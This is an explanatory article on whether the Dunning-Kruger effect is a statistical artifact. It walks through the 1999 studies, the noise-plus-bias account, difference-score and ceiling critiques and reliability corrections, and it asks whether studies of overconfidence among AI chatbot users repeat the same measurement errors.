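# Is the Dunning-Kruger effect a statistical artifact, and does research on AI and overconfidence repeat the error?

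## What did Kruger and Dunning find, and what did they claim?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people who score lowest on a test overestimate their results the most. David Dunning, then a psychologist at Cornell University, and Justin Kruger, then a graduate student there, published it in 1999. They argued that in many fields a person needs the same skill to notice a wrong answer as to produce a right one, so people without the skill make mistakes and cannot see them. Since 2002 other psychologists have disputed that explanation on statistical grounds. Self-estimates are imprecise and most people are optimistic about themselves, and the critics argue that these two facts could produce the same pattern even if unskilled people were no worse than anyone else at seeing their own mistakes. Several groups have since studied whether artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots make their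 users overconfident, and have described the results in terms of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

### Scores, ranks and the quartile graph

Suppose twenty students take a test of thirty questions. Maya gets 8 right and outscores two of the twenty, which puts her at the 10th percentile, since a percentile is the share of the group that a person outscores. The teacher ranks the class by score and divides it into four groups of five, called quartiles. Maya is in the bottom quartile. The teacher then asks all the students to guess how many questions they got right. Maya guesses 15, which is her self-estimate. Her difference score is her self-estimate minus her real score, or +7, and a positive number means overestimation. Omar, in the top quartile, gets 26 right and guesses 24, so his difference score is −2.

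The teacher could instead ask the students to guess their percentile. This is harder, because the answer also depends on everyone else's scores. Suppose Nadia gets 20 right and guesses exactly 20, but thinks most of her classmates did worse and puts herself at the 80th percentile. In fact fourteen of them did better, which puts her at the 25th. Her percentile guess was wrong only because she misjudged her classmates' scores.

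Kruger and Dunning sorted students into quartiles by their results and graphed two averages for each quartile: the students' actual percentile and the percentile they gave themselves. The line of actual percentiles climbs steeply whatever the students believed about themselves, because the researchers had already sorted them by those results. The middle of the lowest quarter of any group is near the 12th percentile and the middle of the highest is near the 88th, so the "12th percentile" that appears in summaries of the effect simply follows from dividing a group into four. Only the line of self-estimates can provide information about self-judgment. In the 1999 data, it ran from about the 60th percentile in the lowest quartile to the low 70s in the highest.

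### The experiments

Kruger and Dunning (1999) reported four studies in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, all with Cornell undergraduates. In the first, 65 students rated thirty jokes on a scale from 1 to 11. Eight professional comedians had rated the same jokes, and the researchers dropped one whose ratings did not agree with the others'. Students scored higher the more closely their ratings matched those of the remaining comedians. Each student then estimated the percentile of their own "ability to recognize what's funny" compared with the average Cornell student.

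Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that humor has no answer key, so they next tested subjects that do. In the second study, 45 students answered twenty logic questions from a preparation guide for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In the third, 84 students answered twenty grammar questions, deciding whether the underlined part of a sentence was correct or needed one of four rewordings. Students in both studies estimated their percentile for general ability in the subject, their percentile on the test, and the number of questions they had answered correctly. In the fourth study, 140 students made the same three estimates after attempting ten logic puzzles. Each puzzle showed four cards and a rule, and the student had to pick the cards that would test the rule.

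The bottom quartile held between 11 and 37 students, depending on the study. Its averages were:

| Test | Students in study | Real percentile | Own ranking of ability | Own ranking of test result | Questions right | Guessed number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – | – |
| Logic (LSAT questions) | 45 | 12th | 68th | 62nd | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 61st | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
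| Logic (card puzzles) | 140 | 13th | 55th | 53rd | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

In the best-known summary of the paper, the bottom quartile scored at the 12th percentile and placed itself at the 62nd, which matches the simple average of its ability ratings across the four studies. The 68th percentile, also quoted, comes from the LSAT questions alone. Students in the other three quartiles overestimated themselves by just over 6 percentile points on average, compared with about 50 for the bottom quartile. The top quartile underestimated itself. On the grammar test, its members scored at the 89th percentile but put their result at the 70th.

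The card puzzles gave the most extreme result. Low scorers got almost nothing right but thought they had solved more than half. This result needs some caution, because a student with zero correct answers can only err by guessing too high, and every student in the top quartile had a perfect score and could only err by guessing too low.

The results also depended on whether students estimated their rank or their score. On the LSAT questions, students on average placed themselves at the 61st percentile, well above the true average, which is 50 by definition. But they estimated that they had answered 13.3 questions correctly, close to the actual average of 12.9. The top quartile in grammar underestimated its rank by 19 percentile points but estimated its number of correct answers closely, at 16.9 against an actual 16.4. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that strong students judge their own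 work well and assume that their classmates found the right answers too.

They tested this explanation, along with their idea about low scorers, by inviting the top and bottom quartiles of the grammar study back four to six weeks later. Each student graded five classmates' tests. The top quartile's grades tracked the real scores better, with an average correlation of 0.66 against 0.37 for the bottom quartile (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). Then the students looked at their own tests again and gave new ratings of themselves. The top quartile raised its percentile estimates but did not change its estimates of how many answers were correct, which fits the idea that they had been wrong about other people. The bottom quartile did not lower its estimates. This evidence is useful but thin, because there were 36 students, a correlation over five tests is a rough measure of anyone's judgment,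 and grading a classmate's grammar test only indirectly measures how well someone judges their own.

Low scorers also overestimate themselves well outside Cornell's psychology classes. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) reviews findings on hunters answering questions about firearm safety, laboratory technicians taking an exam on their own procedures, and college debaters. Debaters in the bottom quartile thought they were winning nearly 60 percent of their matches but won 22 percent. In a class of 141 students who had just taken an exam, the bottom quartile overestimated its raw score by nearly 30 percent, so the overestimation does not depend on asking people for percentiles.

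### Three claims under one name

Dunning and Kruger did not choose the name of the effect. In an interview, Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning recalled that someone on the internet had started writing about a "Dunning-Kruger syndrome" and put up a Wikipedia page. The name is still used in different senses. In that interview, Dunning included in the effect "the mechanism that connects those two failures", meaning the failure to perform and the failure to notice it. But in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), a reply to critics, he argued that the effect is real because the pattern of misjudgment remains "regardless of what may be producing it". So a critic who calls the effect an artifact and a defender who calls it real may not disagree, if the critic means the cause and the defender means the measured misjudgments.

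The Dunning-Kruger effect can be split into three claims. The pattern is the observation that low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do. The insight claim is that low scorers are worse at judging how well they did. The dual-burden claim, named after Kruger and Dunning's phrase, is that low scorers' lack of skill causes their lack of insight, and that this causes the pattern.

Kruger and Dunning made all three claims and joined them in one argument. People usually pick the answer that seems best to them. Someone who lacks the skill picks wrong answers and, for the same reason, doesn't recognize that they are wrong. That person counts each unnoticed error as a success and so overestimates the total. Psychologists call judging one's own thinking or performance metacognition, and Kruger and Dunning argued that in logic or grammar it draws on the same knowledge as the task.

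The pattern can hold even if the insight claim is false. Suppose all twenty students in the invented class estimate their score at 18 out of 30 because that is what people usually get, without considering how the test went. The bottom five, who average 9, overestimate by an average of 9 points, and the top five, who average 26, underestimate by an average of 8. The full pattern appears, although none of the students, strong or weak, has any insight into their own performance. A student who actually scored 18 would seem perfectly self-aware, but only by luck.

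Kruger and Dunning's LSAT data come close to this case. The bottom quartile guessed 14.2 correct answers on average and the top quartile 14.0, while their real scores averaged 9.6 and 16.9. Across all 45 students, the correlations between real performance and the three kinds of estimate ran from 0.05 to 0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group that small. The grammar students' guessed scores correlated with their real ones at 0.54, so they had some idea of how they had done. The quartile averages cannot show whether the weakest of them had less of an idea than the strongest.

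The insight claim can be true even if the dual-burden claim is false. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) describe one of their earlier experiments, in which people pointed at a dot, or recalled its position after a delay, and judged their own attempts. The less skilled people had poorer insight. But when the researchers modeled the causes of overestimation, poor performance accounted for nearly all of it, and the contribution of poor insight was too small to distinguish from zero. One reason this can happen is that poor insight makes a guess unreliable but not necessarily too high. Pointing at dots is very different from taking a logic test, and McIntosh and colleagues did not assume that the result would carry over.

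Kruger and Dunning based their case for the dual-burden claim mainly on the last part of the card-puzzle study, in which a short logic lesson led low scorers to lower their estimates of how they had done. They designed that experiment partly to answer an objection they expected, regression to the mean, which is the tendency of people picked for an extreme value on one measure to be less extreme on another.

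Kruger and Dunning also limited their claim to subjects like grammar, where knowing the rules amounts to having the skill. Golf is different, because a golfer can understand the game thoroughly, hit a bad shot and know at once that it was bad. People also need enough knowledge to come up with a plausible answer, so hardly anyone overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs, for example.

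### Misreadings, and why the dispute matters for AI

Kruger and Dunning wrote that "incompetent" meant less competent than one's peers in one particular field, and their least competent participants were Cornell students. They did not report the popular version of the effect, that stupid people are too stupid to know it. Dunning has repeated this point since, including in correspondence for an article published by McGill University (2021): "The effect is about us, not them."

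Another misreading is that the worst performers rated themselves above the best. The NESS's *Misunderstanding Dunning-Kruger* (2019) criticized *The Washington Post* for writing that incompetent people "tend to be more boastful" about what they know. On every percentile question in the 1999 logic and grammar tests, the bottom quartile ranked itself below the top quartile. On the card puzzles, the bottom quartile put its result at the 53rd percentile and the top quartile at the 79th. The closest to an exception was on the LSAT questions, where the bottom quartile guessed it had 14.2 right and the top quartile guessed 14.0. The low scorers had the largest gap between belief and result, which is compatible with their being the least confident group.

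The mistake also appears in research on AI. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026), a study of how university students use AI tutors, cites the 1999 percentiles correctly but then concludes that the least capable students "are most confident in their approaches". *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a looser claim made in public and professional debate, that AI pushes its users up the "Dunning-Kruger curve". Koch considers this too crude a summary of the evidence.

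Other researchers have used both the method and the name. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people twenty LSAT-type questions to solve with ChatGPT, asked them to guess how many they had got right, and compared low scorers with high scorers. They concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. Aalto University announced in its press release for the published study, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, that the effect "vanishes".

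How much such a result means depends on what produced the 1999 graph. If the graph arose because unskilled people cannot see their errors, then a change in it among AI users suggests that AI has changed who can see their own errors. If imprecise guesses and general optimism are enough to produce the graph, it can also change without anyone's insight getting better or worse, for instance because a chatbot raises the weakest scores and leaves little difference between low and high scorers.

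Kruger and Dunning's students had only one score each, but someone who works with a chatbot has both a joint score, earned with its help, and an unaided ability, the score that person would have earned alone. A guess of 16 out of 20 might be accurate for the joint score and far too high for the unaided ability, so a difference score for an AI user means little unless the researcher specifies which one the person was trying to estimate.

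## Can the famous graph appear when the unskilled are no blinder than anyone else?

Yes, the quartile graph comes out much as Kruger and Dunning drew it if strong and weak performers are equally unsure how well they did and equally likely to be slightly optimistic about it. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this argument in 2002, and later critics repeated it with computer-generated data. One short formula is enough to follow the argument and check how much each critic's version explains.

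### The formula

Let P be the percentile a person reached on a test and S the percentile the person guessed. Put each person on a graph as a dot, with P running across and S running up, and draw the straight line that fits the dots best. The slope of that line, b, is the number of points by which the average guess rises when the real percentile rises by one point. If everyone knew exactly where they stood, b would be 1. If the guesses had nothing to do with the results, b would be 0. On average, people who reached percentile P guess

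mean S + b × (P − mean P)

Subtracting P and rearranging gives the difference score:

average difference score at P = (mean S − mean P) − (1 − b) × (P − mean P)

The first bracket is the whole group's optimism, which is the same for everyone. The rest depends on each person's own result and, whenever b is below 1, raises the difference scores of people below the average and lowers those of people above it.

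Suppose people guess the 65th percentile on average and b is 0.2, so that S = 65 + 0.2 × (P − 50). People in the middle of the bottom quartile (P = 12.5) then guess 57.5 on average, which is 45 points too high. People in the middle of the top quartile (P = 87.5) guess 72.5 on average, which is 15 points too low. The table also gives results for a group with the same slope but no optimism, whose average guess is 50.

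| Quartile | Real percentile | Guess (mean 65) | Difference score | Guess (mean 50) | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 | 42.5 | +30 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 | 47.5 | +10 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 | 52.5 | −10 |
| Top | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 | 57.5 | −30 |

The numbers are invented, but the guesses in the optimistic group are close to those in the 1999 study. Nobody in the example is blinder than anyone else, since everyone follows the same rule. People who rank ten percentile points higher guess, on average, two points higher. If guesses also vary around that average by the same amount at every skill level, a low scorer's guess is as informative about their result as a high scorer's.

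Without optimism, the low slope alone makes the bottom quartile guess 30 points too high and the top quartile 30 points too low. Fifteen points of optimism raise every guess, so the bottom quartile's error grows to 45 points and the top quartile's shrinks to 15. The top quartile therefore looks more self-aware because its two errors partly offset each other. In a group that was pessimistic by 15 points, the bottom quartile would be wrong by only 15 points and the top quartile by 45, so the best performers would look less self-aware. Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested that prediction in 2006 by comparing easier and harder tasks.

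The slope also depends on how far apart people's guesses are. The econometricians Magnus and Peresetsky point out in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2022) that critics often treat regression to the mean and imperfect correlation as the same thing. The slope b is the correlation between guesses and results, multiplied by the spread of the guesses and divided by the spread of the results. If every person's guess were exactly 65 + 0.2 × (P − 50), where P is their real percentile rank, the correlation would be 1, and anyone who knew the rule could work out each person's rank from the guess. The bottom quartile would still overestimate itself by 45 points, because people who knew their order well had all avoided extreme answers. So the quartile graph looks the same whether people have little idea how they did or have a good idea and are reluctant to call themselves terrible.

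### Luck in the test and doubt in the person

A low slope can come from measurement error in the test, which a better test would remove, or from how the people who take it judge themselves.

Maya, who got 8 of 30 questions right in the invented class, might usually get 11 on a test like this one, but this time the questions happened to cover topics she had skipped. If she guesses 11 because she knows her usual level, her difference score is +3, even though she has judged her ability perfectly. Sorting a class by score puts many unlucky students like Maya in the bottom quartile and many lucky ones in the top quartile.

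The size of this error depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. If everyone knew their own ability exactly and guessed it, the slope b would equal the reliability. With a reliability of 0.84, the bottom quartile, which averages 37.5 points below the middle, would overestimate itself by 0.16 × 37.5, or 6 points. For luck alone to produce a slope of 0.2, the reliability would have to be 0.2, with chance producing four fifths of the variation in scores. A test that unreliable would be close to useless, though luck probably contributed to the 1999 results, since those tests had only ten to thirty items.

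To remove this error, McIntosh and colleagues recommend sorting people by their results on one set of questions and calculating the difference score from another. Bad luck on the first set then doesn't affect the difference score. They report that steps like this weaken the pattern.

Even with a perfect test, people would still be unsure how well they did. Someone who leaves an exam with only a vague feeling about it can guess more accurately by combining that feeling with a general idea of what people usually get, which moves the guess toward the middle. People who do this as well as possible will still produce the pattern. Suppose the guesses of the group without optimism in the table are the best anyone could make from such vague feelings. Then the people who guess the 40th percentile have an average result at the 40th percentile, and the same holds for every other guess. But if a researcher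 sorts the same people by their results, the bottom quartile has an average guess of 42.5 and an average score of 12.5.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, recommends checking predictions by grouping people according to what they predicted and then looking at what happened. In *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), he added that low scorers do overestimate how well they will do, even if regression to the mean explains all of it, and that this is worth knowing. One reader replied that whether they overestimate themselves depends on the source of the regression. If the source is luck in the test, low scorers' results understate their ability, and they have not overestimated it. If people base their guesses on the population average, the overestimate is real, but it does not require anyone to be too unskilled to notice their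 mistakes. Other readers pointed out that regression to the mean cannot by itself explain why all four quartiles put themselves above the 50th percentile, which also takes optimism.

McIntosh and colleagues call the combination of uncertain guesses and general optimism the noise-plus-bias account. In the formula, the noise makes b small, and the bias is the gap between mean S and mean P. Both describe how people judge themselves, so a critic who accepts this account replaces Kruger and Dunning's explanation with another psychological one.

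### The score on both sides of the comparison

Critics also object to the difference score, S minus P. Because the score subtracts P, it will tend to fall as P rises, whatever people believe about themselves.

When guesses and results are equally spread out, this built-in correlation between the difference score and the result is −√((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between guesses and results. When guesses are unrelated to results, r is 0 and the built-in correlation is −0.71, which would count as a very strong finding in most of psychology. It is −0.45 when r is 0.6 and −0.22 even when r is 0.9. It reaches zero only if the guesses match the results perfectly.

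The economics blogger Blair Fix made this the center of a widely read essay. Fix (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, imagined a research team that tests 1,000 people and finds no relationship at all between their scores and their guesses. The team then calculates each person's error, plots it against the score and finds a huge effect. When it draws the quartile graph, the effect is larger than the one in 1999. Finally the team's data curator confesses to having lost the real data and replaced them with random numbers. Fix concluded that the effect has nothing to do with human psychology. (Statisticians usually keep the word "autocorrelation" for a series of measurements that correlates with its own earlier values. Fix used it for a variable that correlates with itself because it appears on both sides of a comparison.)

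The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Several of Fix's readers saw why, and one used height as an example. If people guessed their own height at random, short people would overestimate it and tall people would underestimate it. That would be a remarkable discovery about people, and it would still be true even though height appears on both sides of the subtraction. The pattern in Fix's 1,000 people is real in the same way. Someone who scores 20 out of 100 and guesses at random has about an 80 percent chance of guessing too high, while someone who scores 80 has about a 20 percent chance.

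Subtracting P neither adds nor removes information. The slope of the difference score against P is always b − 1, so a slope of 0 in the graph of self-estimates is equivalent to a slope of −1 in the graph of difference scores. It is a mistake to expect a difference-score slope of zero if the Dunning-Kruger effect did not exist. That slope would mean that self-estimates rise point for point with results, and no one in this dispute believes that people judge themselves that well. A strong negative correlation between error and score therefore shows that self-estimates follow results imperfectly, but it doesn't show that low scorers have less insight than high scorers.

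Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016) had given a more careful version of the warning in *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*. They treated self-assessments as a mixture of real self-knowledge and random noise. They advised against averaging by quartile and against plotting the difference between self-assessment and score against the score, because noise alone creates patterns in both kinds of graph. They preferred a scatterplot of each person's self-assessment against their score, with a fitted line.

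### What the simulations can prove

The simplest simulation assumes that people have no self-knowledge. *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (Gaze, 2023) describes one that Gaze and Nuhfer's group ran with 1,154 fictional people. They gave each person a random test score and a random self-ranking from 1 to 100, then sorted everyone into quartiles by test score. On average, people in the bottom quartile scored at the 12.5th percentile but ranked themselves at the 50th, so they overestimated themselves by 37.5 points. The formula also gives 37.5 points when b = 0 and there is no optimism.

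Random guesses do not reproduce the whole 1999 graph. If people guessed their percentiles at random, the top quartile would underestimate itself by 37.5 points, as much as the bottom quartile would overestimate itself. Kruger and Dunning's high scorers were much closer to the truth. On the 1999 LSAT questions, the bottom quartile overestimated its percentile by 49.5 points, by Gaze's count. Random guessing would account for 37.5 of those points. The average student guessed the 61st percentile, 11 points above the midpoint, which brings the total to 48.5. If every student had guessed 61, the bottom quartile would have overestimated itself by almost as much as it really did.

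A simulation with random self-estimates proves that the pattern can appear without any difference in insight between low and high scorers, because its fictional people all know nothing about their own performance. That is an extreme assumption rather than a neutral starting point. If it were true of real students, they would be far worse at judging themselves than Kruger and Dunning ever proposed, since in the 1999 account the skilled at least recognize their own right answers. The simulation cannot show that real people guess at random, or that anyone judges themselves well.

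In 2002, Phillip Ackerman and two colleagues ran a fairer simulation, which gave everybody the same small amount of self-knowledge. According to Magnus and Peresetsky, Ackerman's team used two random variables with a correlation of 0.19, one for people's knowledge and the other for their opinion of it, and got a graph like the one from 1999. That correlation is realistic for at least one of Kruger and Dunning's tests, the LSAT questions, where the correlations were no higher.

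In *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (2017), Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues set out to reject the idea that self-assessment is pure noise. They used data from 1,154 real people, from first-year undergraduates to professors, who rated how well they could answer each of 25 questions about scientific reasoning and then answered them. The average rating was 74.8 percent and the average score 73.6 percent, so participants overestimated themselves by only 1.2 points on average. Ratings and scores had a correlation of 0.60. About half of the participants rated themselves within ten points of their real score, and about 5 percent overestimated themselves by more than thirty.

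The same data still gave an X-shaped quartile graph, in which the bottom quartile rated itself too high and the top quartile too low. Nuhfer and colleagues attributed this to noise and the limits of the scale, but their own figures suggest that random measurement error was only part of the cause. They put reliability at 0.84 for the test and 0.93 for the ratings, so even people with perfect self-knowledge would show a correlation of only about 0.88. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.60 by 0.88 gives 0.68, a standard estimate of what the correlation would be if both measures had no random error. That is still well below 1, so a good part of the flattening came from people's real uncertainty about their knowledge.

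Nuhfer and colleagues also compared people by academic rank, which avoids sorting them by their scores. The 448 first- and second-year undergraduates overestimated themselves by 2.1 points on average, and the 69 professors underestimated themselves by 2.4. Fix presented this comparison as the statistically valid test and concluded that the effect disappears when people are grouped this way. An average error near zero is weak evidence by itself, because Nuhfer and colleagues also found one when they filled the academic ranks with random numbers. It is stronger evidence in the real data, where professors scored far higher than beginners and rated themselves correspondingly higher.

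But academic rank is only a rough measure of skill at this test. Eleven percent of the beginners scored in the top quartile, and about a quarter of the professors scored below it. Comparing ranks can miss large errors among the weakest beginners, because stronger beginners may err in the opposite direction and offset them. One of Fix's readers compared this to studying whether short people misjudge their height by comparing children of different ages.

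The professors' errors also clustered more tightly around zero than the beginners' did, a difference the averages do not show. This is some evidence for the insight claim, and it comes from the researchers best known for attacking the Dunning-Kruger graph. But professors with scores near the maximum had little room to overestimate themselves, which weakens the evidence.

Gaze also reported that among real students in the bottom quartile, 16.5 percent significantly overestimated their score and 3.9 percent significantly underestimated it. The remaining students, nearly 80 percent, judged their scores fairly well, which undermines the idea that most weak students are deluded. But overestimators were about four times as common as underestimators, so a milder form of the pattern remained. Some of that imbalance would appear in any group selected for low scores, for statistical reasons alone.

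In the newest simulation in this line of work, *Unskilled but Aware of It*, Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026) compared 11,229 real participants, who took the science test and then estimated their score, with 11,229 simulated people who made no effort and did both at random. They concluded that at least 90 percent of the real participants had made a sincere effort and judged themselves reasonably well, overestimating and underestimating by modest amounts equally often. Random responders could account for nearly all of the people who grossly overestimated themselves.

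Random responding would make the pattern stronger. On a test with four options per question, people who click without reading get about 25 percent right. If they also choose their self-estimates at random, those estimates will average 50 percent, so the bottom quartile gains people who seem to overestimate themselves by 25 points. Nuhfer and Fleisher object to recent psychological work that claims guessing hides the effect.

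Their result is a good reason to check whether participants took a test seriously, especially when the test has no consequences for them. But it shows only that random responders could account for the gross overestimators, not that they do. Someone who tries hard but knows nothing also has to guess on a multiple-choice test and gets the same low score. If that person then gives a high self-estimate, their results look just like those of someone who wasn't paying attention. Telling the two apart would take other information, such as how long each person spent on the questions.

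### The ends of the scale

Magnus and Peresetsky proposed a different mechanism, based on the fact that scores stop at 0 and 100. A student who usually gets 95 has little room to predict too high and plenty of room to predict too low. The reverse is true for a very weak student. For people near either end, uncertainty that would otherwise shift guesses equally in both directions therefore shifts them mostly toward the middle.

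Magnus and Peresetsky tested their model on 665 students at an economics college in Moscow who took a statistics exam between 2016 and 2019. The exam had two parts, and after the first part students predicted their grade for the whole exam. Anyone whose prediction came within 3 points got a bonus point, and 97 percent of students made a prediction. The conditions were better than in most studies of self-assessment because students had a reason to be accurate and predicted a grade, not a rank. The students weren't optimistic on average, predicting 38.6 and scoring 39.8. The researchers then removed each year's average error, so their model has to explain only the slope of the graph, not its asymmetry.

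The model starts with a hidden prediction equal to the student's real grade plus random noise, and the amount of noise is the same for everyone. If the hidden prediction falls between 0 and 100, the student writes it down. Economists call this a censored model because the researcher never sees values beyond the limits. In the first version, a hidden prediction below 0 becomes 0 and one above 100 becomes 100. Real students don't predict exactly 0 or 100, so in the second version a hidden prediction beyond a limit becomes a random number on the allowed side of that limit. Before the limits are applied, b is exactly 1, so any flattening must come from the limits.

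Magnus and Peresetsky reported a "near-perfect" fit and concluded that "there is an effect, but it does not reflect human nature". The quality of the fit depends on how they chose the amount of noise, which they did in two ways. One was maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make all the individual predictions most probable. This gave the noise a standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, of 12.5 points in the first version of the model and about 12.7 in the second, close to the 13.0-point standard deviation of the gap between prediction and grade in the data. But the resulting curve matched the students' average predictions only for low grades, not for high ones. They attributed this to the small number of high grades, since only 14 percent of the students scored above 60.

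The near-perfect curve came from the other method, least squares, which finds the values that bring the model's average line closest to the observed one, regardless of how widely individual students scatter around that line. This fit required 29.6 points of noise, more than twice the size of the errors the students made.

The difference matters because the limits have little effect when the noise is small. With the maximum-likelihood values, the model predicts that a student with a grade of 20 guesses about 1.4 points too high on average, and one with a grade of 80 about 1.8 points too low. With the least-squares values, these errors grow to about 4 and 11 points. So the limits can produce the observed curve only if students are far more uncertain than these students were. With realistic noise, the limits explain a small part of the curve, and the rest must come from a slope that is below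 1 even for students far from either limit.

The argument about limits is stronger for other data. On Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles, the bottom and top quartiles scored at or next to the ends of the scale. Percentiles have the same problem in a milder form, because someone at the 12th percentile can guess at most 12 points too low but up to 88 points too high. Even so, the limits only skew the guesses of people who are unsure of their result, since someone who knows it exactly can guess it correctly as easily at the 2nd percentile as at the 50th.

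## What is left of the effect once the artifacts are removed?

Low scorers still overestimate themselves after researchers correct for luck in the test, though by less than the quartile graph suggests. There is much weaker evidence that they are also worse than high scorers at judging themselves. Studies using two statistical tests designed to detect such a difference have mostly found little or none, with one large British study as the main exception.

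### The 2002 exchange

Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller made the first attempt to remove the artifacts from the data. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (Krueger and Mueller, 2002) repeated the experiment and found the same lopsided result, with large overestimates at the bottom and small underestimates at the top. They then removed the two suspected causes, regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect, one at a time. In both cases, the errors at the two ends were no longer lopsided.

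The same is true of the invented example. Without optimism, the bottom quartile overestimates itself by as much as the top quartile underestimates itself. Without regression, that is, with a slope of 1, both quartiles overestimate themselves by 15 points.

This fits the noise-plus-bias account but is a weak test of it. Quartile averages would behave this way in any group whose guesses rise roughly linearly with their results, even if the weakest members guessed far more erratically than the strongest. The study also included a more informative test. If low scorers overestimate themselves because they can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, a measure of that ability should mediate, or account for, the link between low skill and large errors. Krueger and Mueller tried several candidate mediators and none worked, although that result also depends on how well they measured them.

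They also found that, when guessing their own rank, high scorers were more likely to ignore their estimates of how other people had done.

Kruger and Dunning replied to Krueger and Mueller's critique in the same journal. They agreed that an unreliable test could make the weakest and strongest students look worse at judging themselves than they were, but denied that this could explain the whole pattern. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, a post on the blog Replication Index, later objected that they had answered the smaller of two criticisms. Krueger and Mueller had argued that tests are unreliable, and also that any imperfect link between students' guesses and their results produces the pattern. The reply, like much of the research that followed, addressed only the unreliable tests.

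### Correcting for an unreliable test

Suppose the test in the invented example has a reliability of 0.65. On average, people's true standing is then 65 percent as far from the middle as their measured standing. The bottom quartile scored at the 12.5th percentile, 37.5 points below the middle, so its expected true standing is 0.65 × 37.5, or about 24 points below the middle. This correction moves the group up to roughly the 26th percentile but leaves its members' guesses unchanged.

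| Quartile | Guess | Measured percentile | Difference score | Expected true percentile | Corrected difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 57.5 | 12.5 | +45 | 25.6 | +32 |
| Top | 72.5 | 87.5 | −15 | 74.4 | −2 |

The bottom quartile's overestimate falls from 45 points to 32, and the top quartile's underestimate nearly disappears. Of the original 45 points, 13 came from bad luck on the test and 15 from optimism everyone shared. The other 17 remain because guesses rise too slowly with true ability, and no improvement to the test would remove them.

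Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), including Kruger and Dunning, applied the correction for unreliability to real exam results in *Why the unskilled are unaware*. In the first of five studies, 124 psychology students guessed their results right after a course exam, and the researchers estimated the exam's reliability from a second exam five weeks later. Students' ranks on the two exams had a correlation of only 0.52. Dividing the slope of the students' guesses by that figure made the line steeper and cut the bottom quartile's overestimate of its rank from 49 points to about 44. The researchers concluded that unreliability explained very little of the overestimate.

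But they had corrected the slope without adjusting the bottom quartile's measured standing. Their figure of 44 points describes a student whose true standing is as low as that measured standing, and most students in the quartile were probably not that weak. In the invented example, the slope correction would give an overestimate of 41 points, while the people actually in the quartile overestimate themselves by 32.

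The difference is just as large in the psychology class. The bottom quartile ranked at the 15th percentile on the exam and put its mastery of the course at the 63rd, an overestimate of 48 points. With a reliability of 0.52, its expected true standing was near the 31st percentile, which reduces the overestimate to about 32 points. This correction is probably too large, because some students learned more than others in the five weeks between exams, and those real differences lowered the reliability as if they were luck. The best estimate is between 32 and 48 points.

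None of this applies to students' guesses about their own exam scores. As Replication Index pointed out, an unlucky choice of questions doesn't change the fact that a student got 60 percent of them right. The bottom quartile guessed that it had scored 30.4 out of 40 but had scored 22.2. That gap of about 8 points needs no correction for reliability if the question is whether these students knew how they had just done.

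Ehrlinger and colleagues also studied a debate tournament, where judges scored each speaker over six rounds. Those scores had a reliability of 0.85, so there was little measurement error to correct. Correcting for it reduced the bottom quartile's overestimate from 2.0 points to 1.9, on a scale where nearly all scores fell between 22 and 27.

In his 2011 review, Dunning recognized two arguments from critics, one of which was that any weak link between students' guesses and their results would produce the graph. He answered that this only relabels the phenomenon, because someone still has to explain why the link is so weak. That is fair, but uncertainty shared by strong and weak students would explain the weak link.

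### Hard tasks, cash prizes and the source of the error

Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested the prediction that pessimism would make the best performers look least self-aware. According to Ehrlinger and colleagues, people at every skill level in these tests thought they had done well compared with others after an easy task and badly after a hard one. As a result, low scorers looked accurate on hard tasks, while high scorers greatly underrated themselves.

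Dunning objected that these tasks were mostly trivia questions, on which people often know that they don't know the answer. Ehrlinger and colleagues added that real exams can be difficult without reversing the pattern. Their psychology students averaged 71 percent, and the bottom quartile failed with 55.5 percent but still overestimated itself. This doesn't contradict the noise-plus-bias account, though. Students on average placed their exam results at the 68th percentile, so the class was optimistic despite the difficulty, and an optimistic group should produce the usual graph.

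Another possibility was that low scorers knew how badly they had done and did not want to admit it. In three small studies, Ehrlinger and colleagues gave some participants a reason to be honest. In the first, with 46 gun owners at a shooting competition, they offered some people $10, twice the normal payment, if their confidence in their answers to a gun-safety quiz came within five percentage points of their score. In the second, with 57 undergraduates, they offered some students $100 for guessing exactly how many logic questions they had answered correctly. In the third, with 42 undergraduates, some students expected a professor to interview them about their answers.

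Low scorers didn't become more accurate in any of the three studies. Nobody won the $100. Among the gun owners, the prize made low scorers rank themselves higher, though the bottom quartile was only about eight people. The samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from incentives, but the results make it unlikely that the whole pattern comes from people hiding what they know.

In the same paper, Ehrlinger and colleagues calculated where the errors in percentile guesses come from. A student's percentile guess depends on the student's guesses of their own score and the class average. Using four data sets, three of them from 1999, the researchers estimated how much weight students gave to each. They then replaced one guess at a time with the true figure and worked out what percentile the student would have guessed.

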